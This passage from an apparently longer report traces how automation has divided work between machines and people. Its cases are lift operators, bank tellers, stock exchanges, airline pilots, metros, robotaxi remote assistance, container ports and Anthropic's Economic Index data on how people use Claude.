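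The engineering history suggests that distrust was only part of the reason. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* explains that early push-button lifts answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if they moved slowly. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. These lifts were adequate for a house but useless in a busy office building, even if passengers trusted them.

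Engineers solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s. In 1925 the lift manufacturer Otis applied for patents on a system that could collect several passengers travelling in the same direction. Elevator World, the trade magazine that published Gray's history, describes one version without an operator and another with an operator who pressed the buttons, worked the doors and started the car. The second version could travel to each floor automatically, but it still had a panel of switches for stopping in an emergency, slowing down or skipping floors. Gray interprets this as reluctance to remove operators from large buildings.

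Some owners instead used "dual control", in which an operator ran the lift during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers ran it the rest of the time. The savings could be large. A 1927 estimate put operators' wages for two lifts running day and night at about $4,000 a year.

In busy buildings, the operator's remaining work was mostly judgement about crowds, such as seeing that the car was full and no longer answering calls. In 1953 a Chicago engineer, Charles Lerch, applied for patents on a floor that sensed how much standing room was left and a light that warned waiting passengers to let others out first. An Otis construction supervisor, Joshua Shirley, doubted that lifts without operators could ever cope with heavy office traffic. According to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, he patented a system in which an operator on the ground floor would watch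 several cars by television and dispatch each one.

Equipment that could handle the rush hour arrived at about the same time. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that Otis had installed electronically controlled lifts in an Illinois insurance building. Otis said the lifts made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators. If the seller's figure was roughly right, an owner would have recovered the extra cost quickly.

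Trust then became the main obstacle. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 New Yorker report that owners of new buildings were putting operators in fully automatic lifts until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. Westinghouse and Otis added recorded voices that told passengers what to do. For a few years, some operators worked mainly to reassure passengers. This kind of role is unlikely to last, because passengers stop needing reassurance as they get used to the machine.

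Labour relations also mattered. New York's lift operators went on strike in 1945, bringing much of the city to a halt and costing it $100 million in lost taxes. The strike gave owners a reason to want lifts that didn't need operators. But suitable equipment for busy buildings became available in the following decade, so it is hard to say how much the strike sped up automation.

Lift operators and self-service lifts therefore coexisted for about 60 years. Better controls, safer doors and growing trust ended this arrangement. Operators had made dangerous mistakes, such as closing the doors on someone jumping in, and engineers could prevent many such accidents with door sensors and automatic stopping. The building's owner remained broadly responsible for safety, first as the operator's employer and later for the machine's condition. Operators lost their jobs despite the high stakes because the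 dangerous failures were few and well understood, and devices could prevent most of them.

### Whether lift operators are the only case

Bessen attributed the disappearance of only one occupation, lift operator, largely to automation. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, he found that another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. Bessen checked each occupation that the census had renamed or merged with another, so changes in labels alone don't explain the result.

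His count is correct by its own criteria, but those criteria are strict. An occupation counts as surviving if anyone still does it under some name, so telephone operators do not count as eliminated. Telegraph operators count as lost to obsolescence, because the telegraph itself went out of use. The count also depends on how broad the categories are, since broader ones are less likely to disappear. *Occupational Changes* (Wyatt and Hecker, 2006) used a version of the census data with only 230 occupations.

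Bessen also distinguishes automation from self-service, which moves work from employees to customers, as airport ticket kiosks do. A lift passenger who presses a button does a little of the lift operator's old work, and a caller who dials a number does more of the telephone operator's. By that distinction, even the disappearance of the lift operator was partly a shift to self-service.

### Bank tellers and two kinds of machine

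Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, but the number of tellers did not fall for decades. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the United States had 60,000 cash machines and 500,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010.

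Bessen's explanation is that cash machines let a bank run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. A bank that needs 30% fewer tellers per branch would employ as many as before if it opened 43% more branches. Bessen also says that handling cash became a less important part of the job, and tellers spent more time getting to know customers and selling them financial services.

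Cheaper branches were only one reason for the growth. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) points out that many states relaxed their limits on opening branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Even without cash machines, banks might have opened many of the new branches and employed more tellers in each than they did. The figures therefore show that employment can survive extensive automation, but not that the machines increased it.

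The number of tellers then fell. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts just over 340,000 teller jobs, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010. That implies about 490,000 in 2010, well below the Ford School's figure, so the two sources must be counting differently, but the decline is not in doubt. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to fall another 13% between 2025 and 2035.

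An earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics outlook linked the decline to online and mobile banking, which let customers make many transactions without visiting a branch. Oks (2026) makes the same argument in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Cash machines made branches more attractive to open by doing one of the teller's tasks more cheaply, whereas banking apps remove much of the reason for having a branch. If tellers eventually disappear, Bessen's method might well classify the cause as falling demand, even though software would be the main cause.

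Banks have used both tellers and cash machines for more than 50 years. They still employ tellers, though fewer, because some customers want help or have unusual requests. Banks are responsible for mistakes made by either. They can trace an error to a person when a teller's cash doesn't balance at the end of the day, and since 1978 American law has required them to investigate when a customer complains that a machine paid out the wrong amount.

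### Stock exchanges with and without a floor

Stock exchanges used to rely on people in one room to match buyers with sellers. The New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders to the floor electronically in 1976, but people there still completed the trades. Toronto began matching some orders by computer the following year and closed its floor in 1997. In London, leaving the floor and removing people from individual trades were separate changes. Dealers left the floor within months of the 1986 reforms known as Big Bang but continued to make deals by telephone, and automatic matching for the largest companies' shares followed in 1997.

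The New York Stock Exchange automated most of its trading in late 2006 and early 2007. Software took over most market-making, the business of continually offering to buy and sell. But the exchange kept some market makers on its floor, particularly to oversee the auctions that open and close the day's trading. It also kept brokers who handle large or difficult orders.

When the exchange closed its floor in March 2020 because of COVID-19, trading continued electronically. This shows that the exchange could operate without people on the floor, at least for a time, but not how much those people had contributed.

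The mixed period lasted 20 years in Toronto and had lasted 44 years in New York by the 2020 closure. The firm that sends an order is mainly responsible for errors, though exchanges can cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices. In 2012 faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A person approving each order could have prevented this, but would have made trading at that speed impossible. Regulators instead require brokers to have automatic limits on the orders they send.

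### Jobs that never get a history

Telephone and lift operators are famous examples of automation because their jobs ended. Historians seldom write about jobs that machines have only partly taken over, since these have no clear end to describe. Bessen mentions several such jobs. Barcode scanners cut the time cashiers spend on each checkout by 18% to 19%, but the number of cashiers grew after shops adopted them. Software for searching legal documents became a billion-dollar business while the number of paralegals increased. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet employment in weaving rose.

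This selection also distorts estimates of how long mixed arrangements last. The one in telephone work lasted 59 years at AT&T, which we know only because it has ended. Those for cashiers and paralegals are still in place, so an average of completed cases would leave out the most durable arrangements.

Studies that cover every occupation avoid this problem. In American data from 1980 to 2013, Bessen found that employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. Much of that growth came at the expense of other occupations, which reduced the overall effect to about 0.45% a year. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured how exposed occupations were to new technology over almost two centuries, and found that twentieth-century technology consistently raised demand for occupations that were better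 paid and those that required more education. Both studies measure employment, so they can't show whether the people in those jobs still approve each decision, watch a machine or do something else.

### How far the old machines resemble AI

Firms adopting AI face some of the same obstacles as AT&T. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish uses of AI that fit into an existing process, such as detecting fraudulent payments, from those that require a firm to redesign its work, such as many uses in health care. As an earlier example of redesign, they cite the American tax authority, which had to introduce a new system of taxpayer identification and move work from local branches to central offices when it began processing returns by computer in the 1960s. Where people's work is this closely connected to the rest of the organisation, a capable AI system may have little effect for years.

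AT&T had to pay to install equipment in every exchange, so small towns waited decades for automatic service. Small firms can rent AI models, so the delay between large and small users may be much shorter.

AI errors can also be harder to notice. A telephone switch or a lift did one narrow job by fixed rules, and its user usually noticed at once if it failed. AI can produce a wrong diagnosis or a faulty contract that looks convincing, and the mistake may not come to light for months. Engineers can't guard against every such failure with something like a lift's door sensor, which is a reason to keep human checks for longer than lift owners did.

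But the older machines also left people with work that no machine of the time could attempt, such as answering telephone enquiries and calming nervous lift passengers. This work kept some operators employed for decades after machines had taken over the routine tasks. Current AI can attempt many tasks of this kind, so leaving the exceptions to people is less likely to last as an arrangement than it was in 1950. Electronic trading is the closest of the four cases to AI, because it also runs on software that firms can keep extending to new tasks.

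## Operating records of aircraft, metros, robotaxis and ports

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job makes the rest of it harder. The operator has to watch a machine that nearly always works, which is tiring, and take over when it fails. Failures tend to come in unusual conditions, and by then the operator, who no longer does the job every day, is out of practice. Bainbridge therefore thought operators of automated systems needed more training than people who did the work by hand.

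Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, then let the system fail. People who had left the decisions to the system understood the situation less well than people who had worked without it, and they decided more slowly after the failure. The effect was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. The problem can arise without automation bias, because an operator may know that the machine has failed and still not know what to do.

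In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched itself off, and one of the two pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

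One remedy is to give people more to do, for example by having pilots fly by hand often enough to stay in practice. The opposite remedy is to build a system that never needs a person to take over at short notice, usually because it can stop safely and wait. Airlines keep people involved, while driverless metros and robotaxis stop and wait.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

A long-haul airliner of the early 1950s could have a cockpit crew of five: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems, remained longer. Pilots' unions argued that safety required a third crew member, but in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that the new generation of airliners could fly safely with two pilots.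 Computers that monitored the aircraft's systems took over much of the engineer's work, and two pilots became standard on new airliners.

An autopilot can follow a programmed route from shortly after take-off, hold the aircraft's speed and altitude, and land in fog at suitably equipped airports. The pilots enter the route, monitor the instruments, talk to controllers, avoid bad weather and usually take off and land by hand. A working group of American regulators, airlines and manufacturers estimated in 2013 that pilots also manage a malfunction on about one normal flight in five.

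The autopilot does nearly all the steering in cruise, so manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly this part alone while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting, and the proposal would mean fewer of them. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the European Union's aviation regulator, examined whether this would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit. The project reviewed earlier research, surveyed pilots and ran simulator experiments with single-pilot shifts of two and a half hours.

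Rutten and colleagues concluded that no one can currently demonstrate equal safety. One reason is that a lone pilot may fall ill or asleep without anyone noticing. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that their colleague had become subtly incapacitated. No single instrument detects as wide a range of symptoms as another pilot does. Software could watch for missing or illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed between visits would wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next one.

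Monitoring alone is also tiring, as Bainbridge warned. In the simulator, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

A sleeping pilot is a worse backup than one in the next seat. Earlier research found that people's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after they wake. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can act effectively for only 15 to 30 seconds without an oxygen mask, and the resting pilot would have to wake up before putting one on. While one pilot sleeps, nobody can check the other's decisions. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned.

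Some results favoured the proposal more. Crews whose single-pilot period had just ended early handled an engine fire as well as other crews, and the experiment found no effect of recent sleep on performance. But few crews took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Manufacturers also gave the researchers no details of their planned monitoring systems. The study therefore does not show whether a redesigned cockpit could make flying with one pilot safe enough.

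The savings are uncertain too. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours. EASA, the European regulator, agrees that equal safety cannot be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits. It now plans to develop the new technology in aircraft that still have two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if the technology is shown to improve safety there.

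### Trains that drive themselves with an operator aboard

Metro engineers distinguish four grades of automation. At grade 1 a driver controls the train, and safety equipment stops it if it goes too fast or passes a red signal. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, but someone in the cab operates the doors and starts the train. At grade 3 the cab is empty and an attendant travels with the passengers. At grade 4 the train needs no staff on board.

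London introduced grade 2 on part of the Central line in 1964. On the Victoria line, which opened in 1968, the operator presses two buttons together to leave a station, and the train does the rest, including stopping at signals and restarting. Eight Underground lines now use automatic driving with an operator aboard. This mixed arrangement has lasted about as long as AT&T's combination of operators and dial exchanges, with no sign that it will end. In 2012 the mayor, Boris Johnson, promised driverless Underground trains within a decade, but in 2024 the current mayor said there were no plans for them.

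The operator stays mainly because London's older tunnels have no escape routes beside the track, so staff must lead passengers away if a train stops there in an emergency. Converting a line is also difficult because, during the changeover, the signalling has to handle trains with and without drivers. The Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, avoided that problem because its engineers designed it for driverless trains from the start. It runs at grade 3, so a member of staff still travels on board.

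An old line can nevertheless be converted to grade 4. Between 2007 and 2012, Paris converted Line 1, which opened in 1900, adding platform doors and new trains while passengers continued to use it. Automated lines in Paris can run a train every 85 seconds.

Most metro lines still run with staff aboard their trains. The International Association of Public Transport counted about 1,000 km of lines without onboard staff in early 2018, roughly 7% of the world's metro length. The total has grown since then, especially in China. Unattended trains are much more common on new lines than on old ones, because builders can include platform doors and escape routes from the start. The low worldwide share therefore partly reflects the age of existing lines, and a city building a metro today is more likely to choose unattended trains than that share suggests.

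Removing drivers saves labour, but metros still need control-room staff and people who can reach a broken-down train. Cohen, Barron and colleagues at Imperial College London surveyed metro operators in 2015 and estimated that unattended lines could work with 30% to 70% fewer staff. Wage savings were less certain, because some operators paid the remaining staff more. The lines cost more to build and equip, but the operators reported good reliability. The operators supplied these figures, and many of the lines were new, so automation may not explain all of the difference.

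Unattended running also makes it easier for an operator to run short trains more often. Replacing one long train with two short ones halves the wait for passengers but normally doubles the number of drivers. Without drivers, the main extra costs are trains, energy and maintenance.

After an accident, an operator may bring drivers back only temporarily. In June 2019 an unattended train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the line, injuring more than a dozen people. The operator put drivers on its trains for about three months while engineers corrected the fault, then resumed unattended running.

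### What remote staff do for robotaxis

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has removed the driver from its cars on public streets, which it controls far less than a metro operator controls its track. It still employs remote assistants, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they do not watch the cars continuously. A car that needs help sends a request, and an assistant gives advice. This is an unusual form of exception handling because the car's software decides whether to follow the advice.

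The most recent staffing figures are from February 2026, when about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is about 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so assistants worked less than two minutes per ride on average, including time spent waiting for requests. These figures exclude the people who clean, charge and recover the cars.

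An average may not show what happens when many cars need help at once. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation before crossing junctions that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion. Lenders had a similar problem in the pandemic, when their credit analysts had little spare time for extra cases. A company that relies on people to handle exceptions has to decide how many to employ for its worst day, which may cost much more than staffing for an average day. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants on duty.

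Companies give remote staff different powers. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's event response team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. Tesla told an American senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, wrote in another reply published by Markey's office that its staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it.

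Advice from remote assistants can still cause dangerous mistakes. American accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. All seven companies that the senator questioned said their software would ignore unsafe suggestions, but in this case the ability to reject advice did not prevent the mistake. The software acted on a person's error, which is the reverse of automation bias.

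### Robotaxi crashes compared with human driving

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with far fewer injuries than if people had driven the same distance.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
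| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The company counts its own crashes using reports that American regulators require. For the benchmark, it uses police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. It weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since a mile in a busy centre is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

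Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because American regulators estimate that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The other two benchmarks are not adjusted in this way, so they probably understate how often human drivers crash. The choice of method therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage but is unlikely to account for all of it.

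The figure for serious injuries depends on very few events. Waymo had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo could have had three by chance even if the expected number were eight, but eight would still be 86% below the benchmark. The count may also be too low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it can obtain the police report. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles, too few to measure a difference precisely.

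These results compare driverless cars, supported by remote staff, with ordinary human drivers. They don't show whether a Waymo would be even safer with a trained person at the wheel. Some companies use that arrangement, including Motional, whose vehicles typically have a person on board to supervise them. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car.

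An onboard monitor can react without waiting for a signal from a distant office, but each monitor supervises only one car, so the company saves no labour. The monitor also faces Bainbridge's problem. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. A company also can't tell from crashes recorded with monitors on board how safe the car would be without them, because the monitors may have prevented some crashes and failed to prevent others.

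### Ports that cut labour without moving more containers

Few container terminals are automated, although they look easier to automate than streets because the operator controls the site and can keep people out of the machines' way. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* (2025) counts 76 terminals with some automated operations, 9% of the world's main container terminals. At 50 of them, only the cranes that stack containers in the yard are automated. The others also automate transport across the terminal, and some have remote-controlled or automated cranes for loading ships.

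The main independent comparison is a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation. It concluded that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Automated ports spend less on labour but more on equipment, so the total cost of handling a container may rise or fall depending on local wages. A port's location, size and organisation mattered more than whether it was automated.

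A more recent study had similar results. Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, estimated how efficiently 20 Mediterranean ports used their land and equipment to handle cargo, then tested whether more automated ports scored higher. Automation alone did not necessarily raise efficiency, though ports that handled more containers per ship tended to score higher. With only 20 ports, the study could have missed a modest effect.

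In a 2017 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, respondents, most of them senior managers in the industry, reported that automated ports had operating costs 15% to 35% lower than conventional ones but were 7% to 15% less productive. McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal with no productivity gain would need operating costs 25% lower to justify the investment. One executive said that cranes at fully automated terminals made a little over 20 moves an hour, against the high 30s at many conventional ones. If four cranes share 2,000 moves on a ship, the work takes nearly 23 hours at 22 moves an hour each and under 14 hours at 37, so the ship would wait about nine hours longer at the automated terminal.

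Unexpected events and bad weather help explain why automated port equipment can be slower. *U.S. Ports Have Adopted Some Automation Technologies and Report Varied Effects* (2024), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that automated equipment can't respond to unexpected events without human help, and that rain or fog can block its cameras and sensors when a crane driver might still see. Two operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. A few operators and ports expected to need 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, by which time the machines would be near the end of their working lives. But some also reported better safety, including one terminal that went from two or three injuries a month to none after it introduced automated cranes.

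Companies that own automated terminals report better results than independent studies do. APM Terminals said its automated terminal in Rotterdam needed half the labour of its conventional terminal there, according to Fortune (2018). This is consistent with the independent findings of lower labour costs. A stronger claim comes from *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022), a study commissioned by the Pacific Maritime Association, an employers' group. It found that two automated terminals handled 44% more containers per acre than their neighbours and processed them faster, at times more than twice as fast.

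The figure per acre can be correct even if each crane works more slowly, because automated cranes stack containers higher and closer together. Saving space is valuable in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where terminals have little room to expand, but less so where land is cheap. The study also reports that paid hours of union labour rose by 31.5% at the automated terminals between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the others. So automation need not reduce total employment at a growing terminal, though labour per container would still have fallen if the automated terminals' cargo grew by more than 31.5%.

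Terminal operators are generally satisfied with automation. PortEconomics' *Container terminal automation* identified 62 automated terminals in 2021, and the 32 that answered its survey reported that most of the benefits they had expected materialised. Satisfied operators may have been more willing to answer, and all respondents were judging their own investments. Dockworkers' unions, which also have an interest, commissioned a study from the Spanish research centre CENIT. The International Transport Workers' Federation cites it as finding that productivity is no higher at fully automated terminals. Employers and unions disagree mainly about productivity and jobs, while even the critical studies report that automated terminals spend less on labour.

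### Why some machines can wait for help

The four industries differ in how much of their surroundings they control, how quickly someone must react, what a stoppage costs and who is responsible for harm.

| | Control of surroundings | Time to react | Cost of stopping | Who usually answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Controlled airspace, but not the weather | Seconds to minutes | Cannot stop in flight | Airline, with duties on the captain |
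| Metros | High, especially with platform doors | Train can brake and wait | Delays along the whole line | Metro operator |
| Robotaxis | Low | Under a second in traffic, longer once stopped | Usually one blocked lane | Company, though state laws differ |
| Ports | High inside the terminal | Equipment can usually stop and wait | Delayed ships and trucks | Terminal operator |

Having a safe place to stop seems to matter more for full automation than control of the surroundings. Robotaxis have the least control and run without drivers, while most container terminals have a great deal and still rely on people. The software in a metro train or robotaxi handles anything that requires a reaction within seconds, and if it can't continue, it can usually stop and give a person time to think. Remote staff can then serve many vehicles, because they rarely have to prevent an accident at the last moment.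 By contrast, an airliner that loses an engine over the ocean has to keep flying while someone decides what to do.

Stopping must also cause little enough disruption. A robotaxi that stops may annoy the drivers behind it, but a stopped metro train can trap hundreds of passengers and hold up the trains behind, which is one reason for London to keep an operator on board. In ports, stopping is usually safe, but frequent stops leave expensive equipment idle and delay ships, so trouble handling exceptions can cancel out the savings in wages.

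Removing a pilot also saves much less per passenger than removing a taxi driver, because two pilots' pay is spread over hundreds of passengers, whereas a driver's pay is a large part of the cost of a ride. A mistake by an airline would risk far more lives at once.

Liability explains less of the difference, because a company can be liable in all four industries whether or not it employs someone to operate the machine. Some rules also require particular people to be present, most clearly in aviation, where European law requires two pilots on passenger jets.

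### What the companies do not disclose

None of the seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned would say how often remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate what share of robotaxi rides happen without human help. They can't work it out from the ratio of staff to vehicles either, because 70 people could spend their time on many short requests or a few long ones.

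The crash data are more reliable, because companies have to report crashes to the regulator and researchers can check Waymo's list against those reports. But Waymo supplies the mileage and chooses to publish a comparison with human drivers, which companies with worse records have less reason to do. Waymo's results are therefore good evidence about Waymo, but they don't show how safe robotaxis are in general.

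Waymo's published crash rates also don't show how much of the safety comes from people. If remote assistants had prevented 20 serious crashes over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo would have had about 23 such crashes without them instead of three, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 95% to about 60%. But the assistants may have prevented none if they mainly help cars that have already stopped, and the school bus case shows that they can also introduce errors. The crash rates are consistent with both possibilities. Distinguishing between them would require a record of each request for help, the advice given and what the car would have done without it.

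Aviation records have a similar gap. Investigators examine in detail the accidents that pilots cause or fail to prevent, but a pilot who notices a problem early and corrects it may leave no record.

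## Records of how deployed AI is used

Robotaxi companies keep their records of remote help private, but some AI developers publish summaries of how people use their models. The Economic Index from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the series most directly relevant to the division of work. Since February 2025, it has tracked what people ask Claude to do and how much of each task they hand over.

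### How Anthropic classifies a conversation

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic has a Claude model read a sample of conversations and sort them into five patterns, which Anthropic groups under two headings.

| Pattern | What the user does | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automated |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automated |
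| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmented |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmented |
| Validation | Asks for comments on their own work | Augmented |

A request to "translate this document" is directive. Asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual is a feedback loop, but if the user asked for a few more changes, the exchange might easily count as iteration.

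Anthropic's "augmented" label describes only how the user and the AI interacted, so an augmented conversation may have left the user with a worse result than they would have produced alone. In laboratory experiments, the word meant that a person with AI did better than the person alone.

### Little change in chat, much more delegation by businesses

Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, classified 57% of conversations as augmented and 43% as automated. A January report by Anthropic (2026) puts those starting shares at 56% and 41%, with the rest in neither category. The table uses the 56% and 41% figures for Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The February 2026 figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the index.

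| Data from | Augmented | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

The share of directive conversations, in which users hand over whole tasks, rose from 27% to 39% in the seven months to August 2025, then fell to 32% by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory of earlier conversations, encouraged people to collaborate more. It had also switched to a newer Claude model to classify conversations, which can shift the figures a little. Over the whole 13 months, the share of automated conversations rose by about three percentage points.

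Businesses and developers often use Claude through its API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Anthropic classified 77% of this business use as automated in its report on August 2025 data. In November the share was about three-quarters, and 64% of API exchanges were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

A March report by Anthropic (2026) found that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply". This probably doesn't mean that firms were bringing people back, because by February 2026 a large part of the API sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits one job into many small requests. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Meanwhile, two kinds of API use with little human involvement had at least doubled their share in three months: sales work, such as researching potential customers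 and drafting emails to them, and monitoring markets and proposing trades.

### Why "automated" does not mean unchecked

A lawyer who pastes a contract into Claude, asks for a translation and gets it in one reply has had an automated conversation. The lawyer may then spend an hour checking the translation against the original, but the record doesn't show this. Another user may discuss a letter with Claude for 20 minutes and then send the final version without reading it. The label measures how much the user took part in producing the result, while checking often happens later, outside the conversation. An automated conversation could therefore belong to almost any arrangement in which AI does the work, from one where a person approves every result to full automation.

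The API figures probably make API use look more automated than it is. Each record is a single request and reply, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer exchange, so the classifier has no record of whether the user came back with changes. Claude also judged only 49% of the API tasks successful in November, compared with 67% on Claude.ai. Few firms would let a process run unchecked if half its results were failures, so either someone (or some other software) catches the failures later, or Claude underrates tasks when it is given only a fragment of them.

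The index also doesn't represent work as a whole. Only 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November were for work, and by February personal use had grown to 42%. The same percentages count people asking for recipes and accountants preparing tax returns. All the users are customers of one company, and they do an unusual amount of programming. Demirer and colleagues faced the same limits when they used Claude records to test their model of AI chains.

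Anthropic reports that coding work is moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API, so the steady Claude.ai figures may also miss a change in overall use. Suppose 20 of every 100 Claude.ai conversations moved to the API, with the same augmented share as those that stayed, and all 20 became fully automated. The augmented share on Claude.ai would stay at 53%, but the share across both products would fall to about 42%.

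People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate with it than newer users were, and less likely to give it directive requests, which counts against the idea that collaboration is just a beginner's habit. Anthropic had previously guessed that experienced users would automate more. The experienced users' conversations also succeeded about four percentage points more often after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country, though Claude judged the success. But people who sign up early differ from those who come later, and those who found Claude useless have left the sample, so the comparison can't show that individual users become more collaborative over time.

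### Thirteen rounds in chat, one prompt in an agent

The latest edition of the index, from June 2026, makes more use of a second measure, autonomy, which rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A task can be highly automated but involve little autonomy. For example, translating a paragraph is highly automated if the user asks once and takes the answer, but the original text largely determines the result. Building a website leaves many more choices to Claude.

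Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, an agent for general office work. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of the difference arose because people use the products to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more in Claude Code when making the same things. Blog posts are the clearest example, with a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and one human prompt in Claude Code.

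Claude Code users choose the most capable models far more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This supports Feng and colleagues' argument that a user's role depends on design as well as capability. The remaining gap may also reflect who uses each product, since programmers who already trust agents are more likely to open Claude Code. A single prompt doesn't show how heavily a user rewrote the output, such as a blog post, before publishing it.

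People stayed more involved when the work was more valuable. In chat and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote about a third more in each turn. This is the opposite of what one would expect if firms were removing people from expensive work first, though they may do that later.

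Claude has not handled all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, as Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, pointed out in an article that Fortune (2026) covered. Like Bessen's count of lost occupations, this is a poor measure of how much of each job machines have taken over.

### Who still works on AI-written code

AI does more work in programming than in any other field today, and firms often report the share of their code that it writes. At Google, that share reached 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Engineers had to approve the code, so this was a human-in-the-loop arrangement in the strict sense.

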